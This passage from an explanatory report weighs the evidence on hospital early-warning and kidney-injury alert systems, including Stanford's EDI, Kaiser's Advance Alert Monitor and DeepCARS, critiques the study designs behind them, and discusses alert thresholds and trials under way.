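At the four teaching hospitals, deaths were slightly less common with the alert, but chance could explain that. The difference in the alert's effect between teaching and non-teaching hospitals was statistically strong (p = 0.001). Wilson and colleagues had planned to compare hospitals, but they thought of grouping them this way only after seeing the results. Six hospitals can be split into two groups in 31 ways, so a striking difference is easier to find by chance than the p-value suggests. Even so, the 26 extra deaths among 765 patients at the non-teaching hospitals are hard to dismiss.

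Nobody has explained the extra deaths at the two hospitals. Clinicians who saw the alert ordered intravenous fluid more often, and too much fluid can harm a patient whose kidneys are failing. But across all six hospitals, fewer than 4 more patients in every 100 had such an order, while deaths at the two hospitals rose by 7 per 100 patients. Fluid could explain the whole increase only if those two hospitals reacted to the alert much more strongly than the others. Wilson also wondered whether the alerts distracted staff. "We don't have one clear culprit", he said in Medical Xpress' *Early-warning alerts for acute kidney injury fail to reduce patient risks* (2021).

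In a later randomised trial with more than 5,000 patients, Wilson's team tested a more specific alert, which warned clinicians about drugs that might be damaging the patient's kidneys. MDedge's *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (2022) reports that clinicians stopped more of these drugs, but that only one subgroup of patients did better. Clinicians evidently act more often when an alert is specific, but the benefit to patients depends on how effective that action is.

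The results of research on kidney alerts also vary with study design. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults With Acute Kidney Injury* counts ten earlier non-randomised trials, seven of which reported better outcomes for patients. The three earlier randomised trials were less favourable, and two found signs of harm in some patients. A meta-analysis, *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, found no clear effect on deaths but an increase in dialysis. If the same is true of deterioration alerts, the good results from non-randomised programmes should be given less weight.

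### Patients on either side of a threshold

The Stanford study by Gallo and colleagues has the strongest design of the non-randomised studies. It uses the fact that a patient with an EDI of 64 is about as ill as one with an EDI of 66, but only the score of 66 triggers the alert and the conference between nurses and doctors.

Suppose that, without alerts, 26% of patients with a score of 60 would need an escalation of care, and that this share rises by one percentage point for each point of the score, reaching 31% at 65. If only 21% of patients just above 65 need an escalation, something has lowered the rate by 10 percentage points exactly where the alerts begin. Severity of illness can't explain the drop, because it changes only slightly between 64 and 66. Comparing patients on either side of a threshold in this way is called regression discontinuity, and it comes close to a randomised trial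 as long as nothing else changes at the threshold. Gallo and colleagues found no jump there in any of the characteristics they had measured.

The hospital admitted 9,938 patients to the four units during the study, but the main analysis used only the 963 whose scores were near the threshold. The escalation rate was 10.4 percentage points lower with the alert, but the confidence interval ran from 0.8 to 20.1 points, so the benefit could be very large or almost nothing.

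The estimate also applies only to patients with scores near 65. A patient who scores 90 may be so obviously ill that the doctors are already at the bedside, and one who scores 40 may gain nothing from a conference. Stanford therefore can't assume that lowering the threshold to 50 would prevent escalations at the same rate.

The outcome is also hard to interpret because escalations included calls to the rapid response team as well as cardiac arrests and intensive care transfers. If the alert brings a doctor to the bedside, the nurse may no longer need to call that team, so calls could fall even if the patient is no healthier. Deaths would be a better test, but a study of 963 patients would be unlikely to detect a realistic change in them.

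### Nurses who watch from a distance

In *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (2020), Escobar, Liu and colleagues studied a much larger programme, the Advance Alert Monitor. The health system Kaiser Permanente introduced it at 19 hospitals in northern California between 2016 and 2019.

Ward staff did not see the score, because Kaiser wanted to spare them repeated alerts. When a patient's risk of deteriorating within 12 hours reached 8%, the software notified a specially trained nurse at a remote site, who read the record and contacted a rapid response nurse at the hospital. That nurse did a standard assessment and called the doctor, who could begin treatment, move the patient to intensive care or ask for an urgent palliative care consultation. The remote nurse then checked that everyone had followed the procedure. The rapid response nurses were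 on duty at all hours and had no regular patients.

The comparison group was patients whose scores crossed the same threshold at hospitals that had not yet started the programme. Kaiser Permanente reported that 15.8% of patients in the programme died within 30 days of the alert, compared with 20.4% of the others. This is a relative fall of 23%, or 16% after Escobar and colleagues adjusted for illness, age, long-term trends and differences between hospitals. So nearly a third of the apparent benefit came from other factors, and the adjustment may not have removed all of their effect.

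A staggered introduction is better than a simple before-and-after comparison because, in a given month, some hospitals have the programme and others don't. A general improvement in care should show up in both groups. But Kaiser chose the order at random for only three of the 19 hospitals, and a hospital that was ready early may also have been improving faster in other ways. The comparison group also included patients from the year before any of the hospitals started.

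Even so, this is probably the best evidence that a full response programme saves lives, because it covered 43,949 hospital stays with an alert and the confidence interval (a 10% to 22% lower risk of death) is narrow. It does not show whether seeing a score improves judgement, because the clinicians treating the patients never saw one.

### Before and after at RWJBarnabas

At RWJBarnabas Health, clinicians could see the EDI, and the software also alerted the rapid response team when a patient reached the highest-risk category. Thomas Nahass and colleagues published the results in *NEJM AI* in July 2026. Their results cover 23,132 high-risk patients at two large academic centres, six community teaching hospitals and three non-teaching hospitals (Perry, 2026, *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality*). According to RWJBarnabas Health (2026), in-hospital mortality among these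 high-risk patients fell from 23.1% before the programme to 18.6% after it began. Response teams saw patients in 37.5% of stays, up from 25.3%, but intensive care transfers did not rise significantly.

The odds of death fell by 24% in the raw figures and by 18% after adjustment for patients' risk. The adjusted fall could still have other causes, because hospitals that spend several years preparing a programme like this also train their staff and may improve care in ways unrelated to the score.

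A programme can also change who counts as high-risk. Suppose 1,000 patients reach the red category in a year and 231 of them die. The next year, nurses who know about the score measure vital signs more often, and brief abnormalities put another 200 patients in red, of whom 10 die. The death rate falls from 23.1% to 20.1% even though the programme has saved no one. Adjusting for how ill patients are would correct some of this bias, and counting deaths among all patients on the wards would avoid it.

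Hospital deaths can also fall because more patients die elsewhere. A response team's visit may lead to a conversation about the patient's wishes, after which the patient goes home or to a hospice to die. Kaiser's count of deaths within 30 days is less affected by this, because it includes people who die soon after leaving hospital.

The two EDI programmes also treat opposite changes as signs of success. Stanford counted fewer calls to the rapid response team as a benefit, while the RWJBarnabas programme was supposed to save lives through more visits from the team. Both may be reasonable, but a hospital can't judge an alert by the number of calls unless it has first decided whether it wants more or fewer.

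### Why patients who get a response look healthier

Some researchers compare patients whose alerts staff acted on with patients whose alerts they didn't. This design is much weaker than any of those above. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, followed 35,627 admissions at Inha University Hospital in South Korea. DeepCARS, software that predicts cardiac arrest from four vital signs, flagged 2,906 of them. Staff reassessed or treated 1,409 of these patients within 24 hours, and 1.06% of them had a cardiac arrest on the ward, compared with 2.07% of the other 1,497, whom the researchers call the usual care group.

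Patients could join the treated group only if they had no cardiac arrest before someone responded. The percentages work out to 15 arrests among treated patients and 31 among those who received usual care. This difference could arise even if the response did nothing. If 16 of the 46 arrests happened before staff had time to act, all 16 would be counted under usual care, and an even split of the other 30 would produce the same totals.

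Nobody knows how many arrests came that early. The groups also differed in other ways. Treated patients had higher scores when the alert went off, so they may have been sicker, which would hide a benefit. But the rapid response team worked only on weekdays from 7 am to 6 pm. Patients who set off an alert at night, when hospitals have fewer staff to prevent an arrest, may therefore have been more likely to end up in the untreated group. The researchers adjusted for age, department and condition on admission, but that can't correct for patients who had an arrest before anyone could treat them. Some of the researchers work for VUNO, which makes the software.

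The same problem affects a well-known sepsis study of 6,877 patients, which compared alerts that a clinician confirmed with alerts that nobody confirmed. Taj and colleagues reviewed nine studies, four of which reported a fall in deaths. Three of those four, including this one, were not randomised. Researchers can avoid the problem by counting every patient who crosses the threshold, whether or not staff respond, and comparing them with patients who cross it where no alerts go out. The St. Louis researchers did this in 2011.

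### The prediction, the attention or the protocol

When a programme helps, the benefit could come from the software's choice of patients, the extra time staff spend with them, or a protocol that makes sure someone acts. Rohan Khera, a Yale cardiologist who did not take part in the Taiwanese trial, told Merschel that closer monitoring and more testing might explain its result better than the predictions do. Stephen O'Mahony, senior author on the RWJBarnabas study, credits "the partnership around the algorithm" in RWJBarnabas Health's statement.

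Kaiser reported one of the clearest falls in deaths and added the most staff, but it did not randomise patients. The St. Louis trials randomised wards or patients but provided less support for responding to alerts. Kaiser's apparently better result could be due to its nurses or its weaker study design, and the existing studies can't show which.

A trial could separate the explanations by varying who gets an extra visit from a response nurse:

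| Groups to compare | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Visits to patients chosen by lottery, and usual care | Whether extra attention helps by itself |
| Visits to patients chosen by the model, and the same number by lottery | Whether the prediction adds anything |
| Visits to patients chosen by the model, and the same number by NEWS | Whether a complex model beats a simple score |
| Model alerts sent to a response nurse, and the same alerts sent to the ward nurse | Whether dedicated staff matter |

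Patients chosen by lottery would get extra visits, and staff would still respond to anyone who looked ill. In St. Louis, about 15% of patients with an alert went to intensive care, compared with 4% of all patients, so a nurse who visited patients with alerts might see roughly four times as many who were heading for intensive care as a nurse who visited patients at random. That would save lives only if the nurse could do something for those patients that the ward staff would not have done anyway.

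Adding a protocol to an alert is the most popular proposal, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect. *Impact of an Electronic Alert in Combination with a Care Bundle* reports fewer deaths after a South American hospital combined kidney alerts with a set of standard treatment steps, and argues that alerts alone may do little. However, the study compared patients before and after the change and had no alert-only group.

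### How many alerts a ward can answer

Every response takes a nurse or doctor away from someone else, so a programme can respond to only so many alerts. In *Determining a Clinically Applicable Cutoff in AI Algorithms for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared ways of choosing the threshold for a model at a 708-bed hospital in South Korea. They defined an event as a cardiac arrest or an unplanned transfer to intensive care, and counted several alarms for one patient on the same day as one.

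| Basis for the threshold | Score | Alarms per 100 patients per day | Events caught | Average warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest Youden index | 15 | 19.2 | 78% | 255 minutes |
| Workload of 3 to 10 alarms | 29 | 6.4 | 59% | 219 minutes |
| Best balance of sensitivity and positive predictive value | 60 | 0.7 | 19% | 147 minutes |

In a hospital with 350 patients, the threshold of 15 would produce about 67 alarms a day. If each alarm takes half an hour, that is about 34 hours of work, while one nursing post staffed around the clock provides 24. The threshold of 29 would require about 11 hours a day. Jang and colleagues, some of whom work for the model's maker, conclude that hospitals should choose a threshold based on the workload they can manage.

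This is sensible, but a lack of staff does not make patients with scores between 15 and 29 any safer, and about a fifth of all events occur in this group. The choice of threshold is also partly medical. In the threshold model, the harm of a test includes its burden on the patient, and a hospital could add the harm to the other patients whom the nurse leaves. That harm is greater on a busy night, so the right threshold may be higher then too.

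Kaiser's threshold produced one new alert a day for every 35 patients and caught 49% of the patients who deteriorated. In St. Louis, the researchers accepted a sensitivity of about 40% to keep the number of alerts manageable, and the trial produced about one and a half alerts a day on each ward. The kidney software generated far more alerts, about 38 per patient, including those it logged without showing. A typical patient's alerts reached seven different clinicians, each of whom could easily have assumed that a colleague was dealing with the problem.

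Hospitals can also reduce repeat alerts. According to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, Duke's software sends no further alerts about a patient for six hours after each page, which leaves time for new measurements. But if the patient gets much worse an hour after the nurse's visit, the software won't send another page until the six hours are up.

### Trials under way

VITAL-MD is a larger test of DeepCARS, the Korean software, at four hospitals. Its protocol, *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), describes a stepped-wedge design, in which all the hospitals start without the software and switch to it one at a time in random order. Recruitment ended in March 2026, and the researchers expect the main results in 2027. They will compare all patients who cross the threshold before the switch with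 all who cross it afterwards, whether or not staff respond, which removes the main flaw of the earlier study at Inha.

The hospitals in VITAL-MD added no staff and did not require a response to alerts. The software replaced their existing early warning scores, and each hospital set its threshold to produce about as many alerts as its response team already handled. The study can therefore help show whether better predictions alone reduce cardiac arrests when the workload stays the same. No group gets extra visits without the software, so the study won't answer Khera's question about attention.

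A negative result may be hard to interpret. Kim and colleagues chose the trial's size by assuming that 6.7% of patients who crossed the threshold would have a cardiac arrest under usual care. In the earlier study, only 1.6% of flagged patients did. If the rate is that low again, the trial will have far less than its planned 80% chance of detecting a 40% reduction. The protocol also required hospitals that had never used DeepCARS, but Inha, one of the four trial hospitals, had it on its wards throughout 2023. What staff learned then could have improved care in the "before" period and made the software look less useful.

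A smaller trial at Mott Children's Hospital in Michigan alternates between four weeks with a deterioration score called PICTURE and four weeks without it, twice over. It is expected to end in January 2027, according to its listing on Syfrah (2025). The main measure is whether staff follow the agreed procedure after at least 80% of alerts. The trial can therefore show whether a hospital can get staff to respond reliably, which the researchers in St. Louis never checked, but it isn't designed to show whether the children do better. The same staff work in both periods, so habits they form while using the score may continue when it is unavailable. A larger trial using this design to count deaths would need to allow for that.
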